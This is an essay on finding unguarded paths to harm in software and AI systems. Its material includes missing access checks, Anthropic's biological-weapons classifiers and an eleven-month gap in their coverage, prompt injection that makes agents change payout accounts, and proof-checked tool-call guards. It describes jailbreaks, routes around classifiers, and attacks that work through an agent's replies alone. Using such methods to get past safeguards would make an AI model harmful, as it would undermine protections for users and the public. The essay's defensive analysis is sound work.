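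The shares give only a rough idea of how much work a reviewer faces, because the tools count different things and the standards of proof differ. Producing a working attack is much harder than judging that a check is missing.

### Operations that nobody ever checked

PeX, ACHyb and ACMiner all use existing checks to work out what needs protection. If no developer ever put a check on a dangerous operation, these tools have nothing to compare it with and do not report it.

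Suppose the company ran a tool like PeX when its only check was the approval behind the Delete button. The tool would find the database command that follows the approval, mark it as privileged, and look for other ways to reach it. It would catch the merge page if that page used the same command. But the bulk import, which can lose more records than any employee with a Delete button, replaces the whole customer table with a different command. The tool would miss the import because no check anywhere protects that command, so the tool would not mark it as privileged.

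These tools search backward, but from a list they built by reasoning forward from the checks. The 2002 study depended less on the checks, because its list came from the types of object that needed protection. It could report an operation on a file even if no hook protected that operation anywhere in the kernel. But it also raised many false alarms, because it treated every read or write of a field as needing permission.

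In Android, ACMiner found authorization checks in only 1,995 of the 4,004 entry points, so it did not compare the other 2,009. Most of those may need no check, but the tool cannot show that. Gorski and colleagues acknowledge that comparing code for consistency may miss a vulnerability that is the same everywhere.

In Android's location service, ACMiner flagged one entry point that used a variant of `noteOp` where nine others relied on `checkOp`. A comment in the source code said that `checkOp` was not a security check and that programmers should use `noteOp`, so the flagged entry point was the only correct one of the ten. If it had also used `checkOp`, ACMiner would have had no inconsistency to flag.

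Hu and colleagues admit that ACHyb can't detect a privileged function if no check it recognises ever protects that function. They argue that this is rare because kernel developers are unlikely to have left a privileged function with no checks at all, especially in recent versions.

This is plausible for old functions that many parts of the kernel use. Suppose each programmer who calls a dangerous function has a 5% chance of forgetting the check, independently of the others. The chance that all of them forget is one in 8,000 if there are three callers, but one in 20 if there is only one. A new feature often has a single caller, so the argument is weakest for new code. Programmers also copy from one another and share misunderstandings, as they apparently did in the location service, so their mistakes aren't independent.

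The tools' own results can't show that the case is rare either, because the tools would not have found it. Missing checks in general are common. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (Lu, Pakki and Wu, 2019) reports 278 new ones in Linux, and maintainers accepted patches for 151. But these included checks of every kind, not just permission checks, and the tool found them by comparing similar pieces of code, so they don't show whether the case is rare.

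A better test would use vulnerabilities that people found without this method. Hu and colleagues collected 101 public reports of access-control flaws in Linux, and someone could count how many of the fixes added a check to an operation that had none. Until someone does, the claim that operations with no check are rare is a guess, and even rare ones matter because an attacker needs only one.

### Starting from the object again

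The strongest recent result on missing permission checks comes from web applications, where the same difficulty arises. *ABSENTIA* (2026) contrasts missing checks with SQL injection, in which text from a user runs as part of a database command. A tool can look for SQL injection by tracing the text to the command, using rules written once for each programming language. A missing permission check leaves nothing to trace, and detecting it requires knowing who should be allowed to do what in that application.

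Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, use a language model to supply some of that knowledge, but not to decide whether the code is safe. For each function that handles a web request, the model lists the stored objects that the request can select, what the code does to them, and any lines that may restrict access. Their tool, FLINT, takes the list of objects as given, but treats every listed access as unguarded until a separate program has verified a check in the code.

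One case shows why the researchers verify a language model's conclusions. A business-analysis product let users delete their access tokens, which work like passwords for other software. Before deleting a token, it used a permission library to check whether the user was allowed to. But it gave the library the requester's identity as the token's owner instead of looking up the real owner. The check therefore always passed, and any user who learned the identifier of someone else's token could delete it. When the researchers showed a language model this code and asked for flaws, it reported none. FLINT traced where the values used in the check came from, found that none came from the stored token, and rejected the check.

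Yang and colleagues report 112 new exploitable vulnerabilities. They also tested FLINT on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. It flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model working alone flagged 46.7%. When given 2,926 made-up claims that a check existed, the verifier never cleared an access that the researchers knew was unguarded.

Because FLINT starts from the objects, it can flag an operation that nobody has checked. But its guarantee covers only the accesses the model lists. If the model leaves out a deletion, the verifier doesn't examine it, so the deletion goes unreported even if nothing guards it.

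## What does the method show about safeguards on AI systems?

AI developers publish reports on how they keep their models from helping people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. One important safeguard at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a *classifier*, a separate program that reads what users write and what the model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often the classifier catches such exchanges. A reviewer who works backward from the weapon also needs to know whose conversations the classifier checks.

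### Who the classifier covers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) starts from the harm of a model helping someone obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic set out to find the most likely paths to this harm and put significant obstacles on them. It aimed its classifiers at a narrow class of information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, they are not meant to block single, commonly available facts.

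The guarded operation is harder to identify here than it was for the company's database. Anthropic can't take back the model's help once someone has all they need, so the guarded operation is the model giving the last answer they need. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If that is right, a slower check can still catch misuse in time, and Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers that look for misuse after the model has replied. If a short exchange were enough, these classifiers could catch the misuse too late, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in that case.

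Some customers are exempt from the real-time classifiers because their legitimate work requires answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organization is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its systems secure. This vetting takes the place of the classifiers, but it happens before the customer asks anything and approves only the organization, so it can't stop someone who later steals the organization's access key. Anthropic therefore also monitors what exempt customers do and watches for leaked keys.

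Other companies can also host Anthropic's models on their own systems, where the safeguards may differ. Anthropic says it has documented how those models meet its standard, but it keeps the document confidential, so an outside reviewer would have to leave that row of the table blank.

By 2026, developers were releasing whole products without the usual restrictions. Anthropic's system card (its public safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

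OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a similar approach with a model for biologists. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI limits access to trusted organizations, including qualified scientists and government partners. OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and calls trusted access the primary safeguard. Measuring how often the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses such questions would reveal nothing about the path to harm through this model.

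### What the classifier's test results measure

Anthropic tested its classifiers on several sets of prompts before release. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one outside set of test questions, 72.3% of another, and every prompt from an internal trial on planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected to block all of the outside questions, because their writers had left out the most hazardous topics. Anthropic also disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting examples.

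People had attacked an earlier version in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. In another trial, novices with a working jailbreak did no better at planning how to obtain a virus than novices with only internet search, though each group had just eight people.

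These results are good evidence of how well the classifiers work, but they don't measure how much traffic the classifiers cover. Anthropic gave every test prompt to the classifiers, and every participant in the challenge attacked a system running them, so the results would have been the same if Anthropic had exempted half its customers from the classifiers. With a block rate of 99.7%, most successful attempts would come by a route without a classifier if more than about 0.3% of harmful attempts took that route and nothing else stopped them.

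OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a broader test, in which testers try to get past all of the company's defenses, as a determined attacker would. They may find a route around a check as well as a weakness in it. Few people can both break a model and judge whether a biology answer is dangerous, so OpenAI pairs expert testers with biologists for the most sophisticated tests.

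Anthropic's 2025 report also covers seven ways an attacker might get lasting help. The table sorts the evidence for each using the labels from the company's review.

| How an attacker might get help | What Anthropic relies on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a jailbreak that anyone can find online | Classifiers and quick repairs | Tested |
| Finding a new jailbreak | Other people finding and reporting it first | Argued |
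| Buying a secret jailbreak | The same, plus the risk of being caught | Argued |
| Misusing a trusted customer's exemption | Vetting and monitoring | Argued |
| Stealing the model | Security controls | Argued |
| Using a copy that someone else stole and shared | Security controls and shutting the copy down | Argued |
| Asking questions that seem harmless | Classifiers designed to catch this | Argued |

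This is closer to backward mapping than a block rate is, because it includes routes on which the classifiers never run. Some of the arguments are also plausible. For example, stealing a model is presumably much harder than searching the web for a jailbreak. Anthropic admits that its standard could be read as requiring protection on every path, including unlikely ones, but thinks the benefit would be too small to justify it. A developer can reasonably do less to protect an unlikely path, but only after someone has listed that path.

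### Eleven months without the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on one such path, the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

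None of the seven routes in the 2025 report describes these people. The nearest is the exemption for trusted customers, but this gap seems to have been an accident. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) traces it to a setting meant for internal testing. The setting turned off both blocking and the labels that the classifier would have added to the logs, so nothing marked dangerous conversations for human review. The logs would therefore have contained no warnings whether or not any of the 50,000 people had misused the system.

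Anthropic could investigate later because it had kept conversations from the platforms. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search them for dangerous content. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that had not come from authorized testing and found no misuse that would have given an attacker usable help. That finding is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 chose which conversations to flag.

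Anthropic came close to anticipating the problem in its 2025 report. It discussed periods when its output classifiers might be down, which it expected to be rare, and planned to keep an inventory of its models across products and test whether the safeguards worked consistently. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers were off on the feedback platforms at the time, but Anthropic had left those platforms out of the report's scope and, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), had not noticed the gap.

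An inventory of products could leave out a platform that no customer uses. A reviewer working backward from the harm would instead list everyone who can get an answer from the model, and would be unlikely to miss 50,000 contractors. The reviewer would then have to send a test prompt through the feedback platform itself, because the classifier would have worked in a test on the public website.

In STPA, the method that examines who can give which commands, turning off blocking counts as a command. It may be safe during an internal test but dangerous if it stays in force afterwards, so an STPA analyst would also ask how anyone would find out that blocking was still off. The classifier's logs were an obvious place to look, but the setting that turned off blocking had also disabled them.

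People also relied on an unverified setting in some of the 2026 safety evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had given Claude access.

### Looking for routes that avoid human approval

The guards described so far control a model's answers to people. An AI agent can also act by calling *tools*, which are software for tasks such as sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a record. The model outputs the tool's name and the values to use, such as an amount of money, and the surrounding program runs the tool.

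Developers often write an agent's work as a graph of steps, such as model calls, tool calls, branches and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from agents built with four popular frameworks and checks it for mistakes before the agent runs. The program has two tests for human approval.

The simpler test checks whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere. The company with the customer records would pass because its Delete button requires approval, even though the five other ways to remove a record don't. The stricter test checks whether every route to a sensitive tool goes through an approval step. Agentproof does this with the separating-set search described earlier, but runs it forward. It deletes the approval steps and reports any route from the start that still reaches the tool.

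Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows, each with 5 to 12 steps. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included common mistakes, so the results don't show how common those mistakes are in real agents. Ten workflows failed the simpler test because they had no approval step. They don't give results for the stricter test, which would find an approval step that the agent can bypass.

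Not all ten failures were mistakes, because some of the tasks carried little risk. Xavier and colleagues count one as a false alarm and give the test a precision of 75%, which implies that only three were clear mistakes and the other six were debatable.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for searching the graph. They wrote 15 rules, many about the order of steps, such as requiring a person to review an email after the agent drafts it. They then simulated ten random runs of each workflow. In one workflow, the review was missing on a path that none of the ten runs took, so only the graph search found the problem. The search is also fast, with the structural checks taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

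The result depends on the graph being right. For one framework, LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes an approval step by looking for "human" in its name. If a developer calls the step "manager sign-off", Agentproof will raise a false alarm. A step called "humanize reply", which only makes the text sound friendlier, would presumably count as an approval and could hide a real gap. Some frameworks also let the graph change while the agent runs, and then somebody has to repeat the search. Even a correct graph shows only that the route includes an approval step, so a reviewer still has to find out what the approver sees and whether they can refuse.

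### Being able to call a tool and being allowed to

An agent that handles refunds needs a refund tool, but that doesn't mean it may send any amount to any account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* distinguishes *capability gating*, which decides which tools an agent can call, from *per-call authorization*, which decides whether a call with particular values is allowed.

The difference matters because agents read text written by strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them using its own legitimate access. The list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this because the agent is using a permitted tool. Security researchers call a program tricked this way a *confused deputy*.

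LangChain doesn't check the values in a call against a policy by default. The audit found the same gap in the public code of another framework, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. Stripe's toolkit allowed only listed actions and worked within the limits of the developer's access key, but within those limits it passed on whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

A demonstration used a mock payment system and a scripted response in place of a real model's output. The response contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. An added check that compared the account with a list of verified accounts blocked the same request.

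This list has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. If the agent could add accounts to it, an attacker who controlled the agent could add the receiving account and then request the payment. O'Hara's power to change the permissions on file X creates the same problem, so a reviewer has to list the ways to change the policy as well as the ways to call the tool.

An early version of the added check refused any payment above a maximum, but it let through a special value that computers use for "not a number", because that value never counts as larger than anything. The current version accepts only ordinary numbers within the permitted range. It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again.

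One independent researcher did the audit, which covers default settings in particular versions of the code. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the public code doesn't show. The audit therefore doesn't show how many working agents lack a check between the model's request and the payment, but it gives reviewers good reason to ask what happens there.

### What a proof about a guard assumes

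*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that a check makes the right decisions, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The check, called LeanGuard, compares each tool call with written rules before the tool runs. One rule requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange that the agent is about to make. LeanGuard looks for that confirmation in trusted records, so the agent can't satisfy the rule just by claiming that the customer agreed. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and any call for which it lacks the necessary information.

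Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies the rules, and they tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with five models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it. None of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped took effect.

Sankar and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the information LeanGuard receives is accurate and every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard. The proof assumes the second condition, which is called complete mediation. Suppose a developer gave the agent another connection to the order database, perhaps to speed up searches, and that connection could also change orders. The proof would still be valid, but the agent could change an order without the call passing through LeanGuard.

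The check in the framework audit depends on the same condition, as does any guard placed at a single point in a system. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured how much of an agent's behavior such guards examine and found that they checked only the actions that passed through the point where they were placed.

The condition about accurate information can fail too. In the customer-service tests, a separate language model simulated the screen where the customer confirms a change, and it sometimes produced a wrong confirmation. LeanGuard would then correctly apply its rule to a false record. The proof also can't show that the rules match the original policy. Sankar and colleagues drafted the rules with a language model's help, corrected them by hand, and included only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls could enforce.

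What lies outside those parts depends on the harm. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against simulated attacks on agents. It reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but much of this protection came from giving the agents no permission to change anything. That restriction also cut the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Some attacks, however, needed only the agent's reply. In the customer-service and travel tests, these attacks still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard. In the medical tests, an attacker could get the agent to give a false diagnosis or ignore an allergy.

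A reviewer who started from the tools would miss that path, because the agent doesn't call a tool. If they started instead from a patient taking the wrong drug, they would have to consider who might have told the patient to take it, including the agent in its reply.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result for a program that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. Few attacks succeeded against it, and the paper traces the successful ones in the travel tests to two causes. One attack needed only the agent's words, so there was no tool call to refuse. In the other, the agent added an entry to a calendar, and the program checked the call but allowed it because its rule was weaker than the written policy. A stricter rule would fix the calendar problem, but no rule about tool calls would stop the first attack.

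## How complete can the list of paths be?

A sceptic could accept the method so far and still object that it only replaces one unverified assumption with another. Instead of assuming that every attempt reaches the approval check, the tester assumes that every path is on the list. The company could mark every row of its table "Tested" and still have no evidence that the table includes every path.

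The objection is logically correct. The harm is impossible if every path is on the list and every path on the list is covered, but the searches and tests described so far verify only the second condition. A graph search is exhaustive only within the graph that somebody drew. Tools that use existing checks to infer what needs protection overlook operations that nobody checked. AECL's fault tree started from the right harm but left out software errors.

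One advantage the list has over the tester's assumption is that it is written down. A tester seldom writes "every deletion goes through the website", so nobody gets a chance to disagree, whereas anyone can read a list of six paths and add a seventh. How much this helps depends on how well readers can tell that something is missing.

### Noticing what a diagram leaves out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

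The instructions told every group that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 trip delays caused by a car not starting fell under each branch.

A student who noticed that the starting system was missing should have counted its failures under "all other problems". Students with the full tree put about 8 delays in 100 there, and another 39 under the three branches the second group never saw. The second group should therefore have put about 47 under "other", but *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that its figure was only double the first group's. The second group put fewer than 10 of the 39 missing delays under "other" and attributed the rest to the battery, fuel and engine branches it could see.

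In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. So if the company's list is missing a path, its managers may underestimate how often records get lost and spend less on looking for the cause.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had worked for about 15 years on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

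Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compare three possible explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which category a cause belongs in, and count a dead starter motor under "battery", for example. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Confusion about categories would do little damage in a review, because the reviewer has at least thought of the cause. Trust in the diagram would do more damage, and it presumably grows the more official the diagram looks.

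Safety engineers disagree about how much the experiment shows about reviews. On a system safety mailing list, Patrick Graydon objected that the participants had only used the tree to make estimates and that nobody had asked them to check it. The instructions support his objection, since they introduced the diagram as an aid to thinking about the problem.

In *NYTimes*, the thread in which the two of them argued, Squair (2014) replied that real reviewers miss omissions too. He cited an examination of three published safety cases, which are documents written to argue that a system is safe enough to use. All three lacked relevant evidence. One, about European airspace, left out how different geographical areas might affect each other. In another, about an underground repository, the writers chose their scenarios by expert judgment and kept no record of the ones they rejected.

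Squair's examples show that reviewers let some omissions through, but not how many others they caught. To measure that, someone has to ask people to find everything, then count what they miss.

### Counting what reviewers miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, did this for STRIDE, a method for finding security threats. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, then considers six kinds of threat: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying an action afterwards, disclosing information, making the system unavailable, and gaining extra privileges. Each kind comes with trees of more specific threats, which serve as checklists.

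The participants were 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online, and each team spent about 25 hours on it. Two security experts decided which threats in the checklists applied to the system, and compared them with each team's report. On average, a team found 21 real threats, missed 39, and listed 5 that weren't real. Teams found an average of 36% of the real threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and found 31%.

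The students missed these threats with the checklists in front of them. The experts also counted a threat as missed only if it was in the STRIDE checklists, so the figures leave out any threat the checklists don't cover. The true share could therefore be lower than 36%.

One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that they didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, which suggests that a reviewer who finds the search easy may be missing threats.

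The study used only one system, and professionals might do better than students. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

Experts can also be badly wrong about how much they know. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. A reviewer who is confident that the list of paths is complete could be making the same mistake.

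In the STRIDE study, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most missed threats. If different teams miss different threats, combining their lists should help. With a 36% chance each of finding any given threat, independently of the others, two teams would find 59% of the threats and five would find 89%, but it would take eleven to get past 99%. Real teams would do worse, since some threats are harder for every team to find.

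This supports Schneier's advice to hand an attack tree to other people, but someone who sees the existing tree first may think mainly about the branches already on it, as the students did with the car. It is probably better for each reviewer to write a list alone before anyone compares lists.

Drawing on past incidents has a similar drawback. Slovic and colleagues quote research which found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining a flood larger than the ones they remembered. A company that once lost a record in a merge will look hard at the merge page, and perhaps less hard at a feature that has never caused trouble. Having a language model write the list doesn't solve the problem either. The tool FLINT used one to list what a web application can access, and it verified only the accesses on that list.

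### Starting from a part instead of a harm

An analyst can also reason forward from a component or a failure, instead of a check, to work out what could follow from it. This can uncover a harm that nobody has named, which a backward search cannot do because the analyst has to choose the harm before starting.

Suppose the company's website has a bulk-edit page, where an employee can change something for many selected customers at once. An employee who pastes the wrong email address into it could send 5,000 customers' invoices to a stranger. No record is lost, so the company could work on its tree for a year without finding this. Someone who started from the bulk-edit page and asked what it could do might think of it in a few minutes.

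The best-known forward method in safety engineering is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). The analyst lists the parts of a system, works out how each part could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure for its severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it. In the version described below, each score runs from 1 to 5, and the analyst multiplies the three to get a priority number of up to 125.

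Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared FMEA with STPA, which works down from the harm. Most earlier comparisons had favoured STPA, but according to Sulaman and colleagues, people involved in developing STPA had carried out the ones that compared it with forward methods. The 2017 comparison used a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another then applied FMEA without looking at the STPA results, and took about as long.

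The totals were almost the same, with 22 hazards from STPA and 21 from FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. (The split depends on how one counts, because two of the STPA hazards each match two from FMEA. Counting each match once gives 11 found by both, 11 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA.)

Only STPA produced the case in which the engine keeps driving the car because a signal to switch it off never arrives, and only FMEA produced the case in which an attacker pretends to be one of the system's sensors. The analyst rated that attack very unlikely, so its priority number was just 15, and a team working from the top of the ranking might never have reached it.

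Only one analyst used each method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Either way, more than half of the 30 hazards were on only one of the two lists, so neither list was close to complete.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch has marks. If two lists contain *a* and *b* hazards, and *m* of them are on both, the estimated total is:

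*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

If we count each match once, the STPA list has 22 hazards and the FMEA list has 19, with 11 in common. This gives an estimated total of 38 hazards, 8 more than the two analysts found. The paper's own count gives about 36.

The calculation assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, an obvious hazard will probably be on both, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of hazard that nobody looks for. Neither list included a human error, for example. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but a driver who brakes during automatic braking turns the system off for that collision, so a driver's mistake could matter. The company could still use this calculation with two reviewers' lists, as long as it treats the result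 as a minimum.

Forward analysis also has gaps. FMEA examines one cause at a time, so it would not connect a mistaken merge with a backup that expires a month later. It also tends to produce a long list of failures that lead to nothing serious. Like an STPA diagram, it leaves out any part that everybody has forgotten.

Since the two directions miss different things, some engineers use both. On two spacecraft projects in the 1990s, engineers started with the states that the critical software must never enter and the ways it could fail. They searched forward from each one for its consequences and backward for whatever might contribute to it. The forward search indicates whether a state matters, and the backward search indicates whether the system could get into it.

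They found some ambiguous, inconsistent and missing requirements, along with four significant issues that the projects had not resolved, involving complicated interfaces between systems and unexpected dependencies. No second team searched in only one direction, so the results don't show how much combining the two directions added. But one would expect the combination to help with interfaces and dependencies, because the people who know one part of a system often don't know what another part does with its output.

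### A seventh way to lose a record

The bulk-edit page can do more than misdirect invoices. To analyse it forward, a reviewer asks what it can do to a customer's record. It can change the address, change several fields at once, or blank every field for every customer the employee has selected.

Afterwards, the database still has a row for customer 4711, and the website still lists the customer. But the name, address, orders and payments are gone, and the company can't recover them once the backups expire. No second employee agreed to this, so it is the harm the company set out to prevent.

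The company's tree lists six ways to remove a record but leaves out losing one through editing. The top line of the tree is the permanent loss of a record, but on the next line the reviewer wrote that the database *removes* the record. Everything below that line is a way of removing one, so the reviewer had no reason to think about editing.

This happened even though the company had tried to avoid such mistakes by describing the harm in terms of its effect. The reviewer had also asked what could change the database record, but then considered only commands that make a record disappear.

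Working in smaller steps might have prevented the error. The immediate cause of the loss is that the database no longer holds the record's contents. That can happen because the database removes the row or overwrites it. A careful analyst could have found overwriting by working backward, but it is much easier to notice when looking at a page full of editable fields.

In the third year of the STRIDE study, the students and the company each missed an operation that the other had considered. Before looking for threats, the students wrote rules about who could do what. These rules covered operations such as creating and updating information but not deleting it, although deletion mattered in that system. The company had thought carefully about deletion but forgotten about updates.

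The company's two existing checks don't block the seventh path. The bulk-edit page sends the database a command to change a record, not remove one, so the database check never runs. The check on the retention setting doesn't apply either. Because the seventh path can combine with either of the two ways of being left without a backup, it adds two minimal cut sets that neither check breaks, bringing the total from 12 to 14.

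The nightly comparison wouldn't reveal the loss, because it checks only records that the database removed. A safeguard that restores missing records from old backups would fail for the same reason if it searched only for customer numbers that had disappeared. A count of customers wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the total would still be correct.

FMEA might have missed the path too, if the analyst had asked only how the bulk-edit page could fail. The page is working correctly when it blanks out every field as the employee instructed. The analyst should also ask what the page can do when it works, including when someone gives it a foolish or dishonest instruction.

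The reviewer should repair the tree by changing its second line to say that the database no longer holds the record's contents, then putting removal and overwriting beneath it. Adding the bulk-edit page as a seventh way to "remove" a record would leave the original mistake in place. After correcting the line, the reviewer can go through the six prompts again for overwriting. For example, the import could load a file with empty columns, and the support script could overwrite fields as easily as it removes rows.

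The company also has to decide which edits count as losing a record, because the statement of the harm doesn't make this clear. Employees often correct addresses, and nobody would call the old address a lost record. A customer's record is clearly lost if the name, orders and payments are all gone, but it is harder to classify if only three years of payments are missing.

### What the company can claim

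Finding the seventh path doesn't rule out an eighth, so the company can't honestly say that its records are safe from unapproved loss, however long it spends on the list. It can still report which paths it knows about and what covers each, provided it also states the harm, the model of the system it used, and the date of the list.

The model includes everything the reviewers took for granted. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) note that such assumptions are an important source of knowledge about a system's design, but in practice people leave them implicit. The company's reviewers assumed that a record is safe as long as its row is in the database. If they had written that down, the programmer who built the bulk-edit page could have told them it was wrong.

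They should write down their other assumptions too, such as that the backups can be restored and that nobody can reach the database's disks directly. Recording the paths they considered and rejected, with the reasons, also helps a later reader tell a path that somebody ruled out from one that nobody thought of. The repository's safety case did not include such a record.

Suppose the company has fixed the gap in its approval of parent accounts and finished its tests. It might then claim that on 3 March, three reviewers working separately knew of seven ways to permanently lose a customer's record without a second employee's agreement. Two checks cover the six that remove the record. No check yet covers the seventh, overwriting, and the reviewers have not finished listing the ways it could happen. An attached page lists their assumptions and the website's features on that date, so a programmer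 who adds a feature in April can see that nobody has considered it.

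## How can a design have fewer paths, and keep them covered as it changes?

Nobody had listed overwriting as a way to lose a record, so neither of the company's checks stops it. The reviewers can add it to the tree now, but the next missing path will also go unchecked unless the design covers paths that nobody has listed. A designer can work toward this by removing paths, by allowing only what has been approved in advance, and by placing the check at the operation it guards.

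Removing a path is the simplest of these. Employees use the bulk import to add customers, so the company could rewrite it to add new records and never replace existing ones. The merge page could keep both records and hide one of them. Neither feature could then lose a record, which removes four of the 14 minimal cut sets from the tree without adding any checks. However, someone may have relied on the old behavior, for instance to replace a table full of errors.

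Refusing by default would have stopped the bulk-edit page. The company's database currently requires approval only for commands that remove a record. It could instead allow a short list of harmless changes, such as adding an order or replacing one valid address with another, and refuse everything else unless a second employee has approved it. A command to blank every field isn't on that list, so it would have failed the first time anyone tried it, and the programmer's complaint would have revealed the path. The entries have to be narrow, because if the list allowed "update a customer", the bulk-edit page would work as before.

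### Refusing text that could run as a program

Google has combined these ideas to defend against *cross-site scripting*, an attack in which a stranger's text runs as a program in someone else's browser. Kern (2014), in *Securing the Tangled Web*, gives the example of a photo-sharing site that announces a new album by inserting the album's title into a web page. An attacker can put code in the title. If the site inserts the title unaltered, the code runs in the browser of anyone who receives the announcement and can do anything that person could do on the site.

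Here the guarded operation is the browser interpreting text as page content or code. Programmers can trigger it in many ways, for example by assigning text to the `innerHTML` property.

A reviewer using backward mapping would find every such operation and trace its text back to the source. The album title leads back through the page and the server to the database, and from there to another user, who typed it in earlier. According to Kern, a large application has hundreds if not thousands of these routes, which branch and merge, and programmers keep changing the code. Google's security team found that inspection and testing caught bugs but gave little confidence that none were left.

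Google's solution makes most of this tracing unnecessary. Programmers treat all ordinary text as untrusted, wherever it came from, and may not use the dangerous operations directly. They call safe versions, which either neutralize the text or require it to have a special *type*, a label that the programming tools track. The type SafeHtml, for example, marks text that is safe to insert into a page. Application code can get a SafeHtml value only from a small set of functions that security experts have reviewed, such as a *sanitizer*, which removes anything that could run.

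A reviewer can then concentrate on those functions and doesn't need to know how the album title reached the page. The operation at the end of the route won't treat ordinary text as code, even if the text arrived by a route that nobody has thought of.

One large Google application had 31 reported cross-site scripting bugs in 2012, before it adopted this design, and four in the year to mid-2014. Another, which was still converting its code, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these figures anecdotal, because the size of the applications and the training of their programmers may also have affected them.

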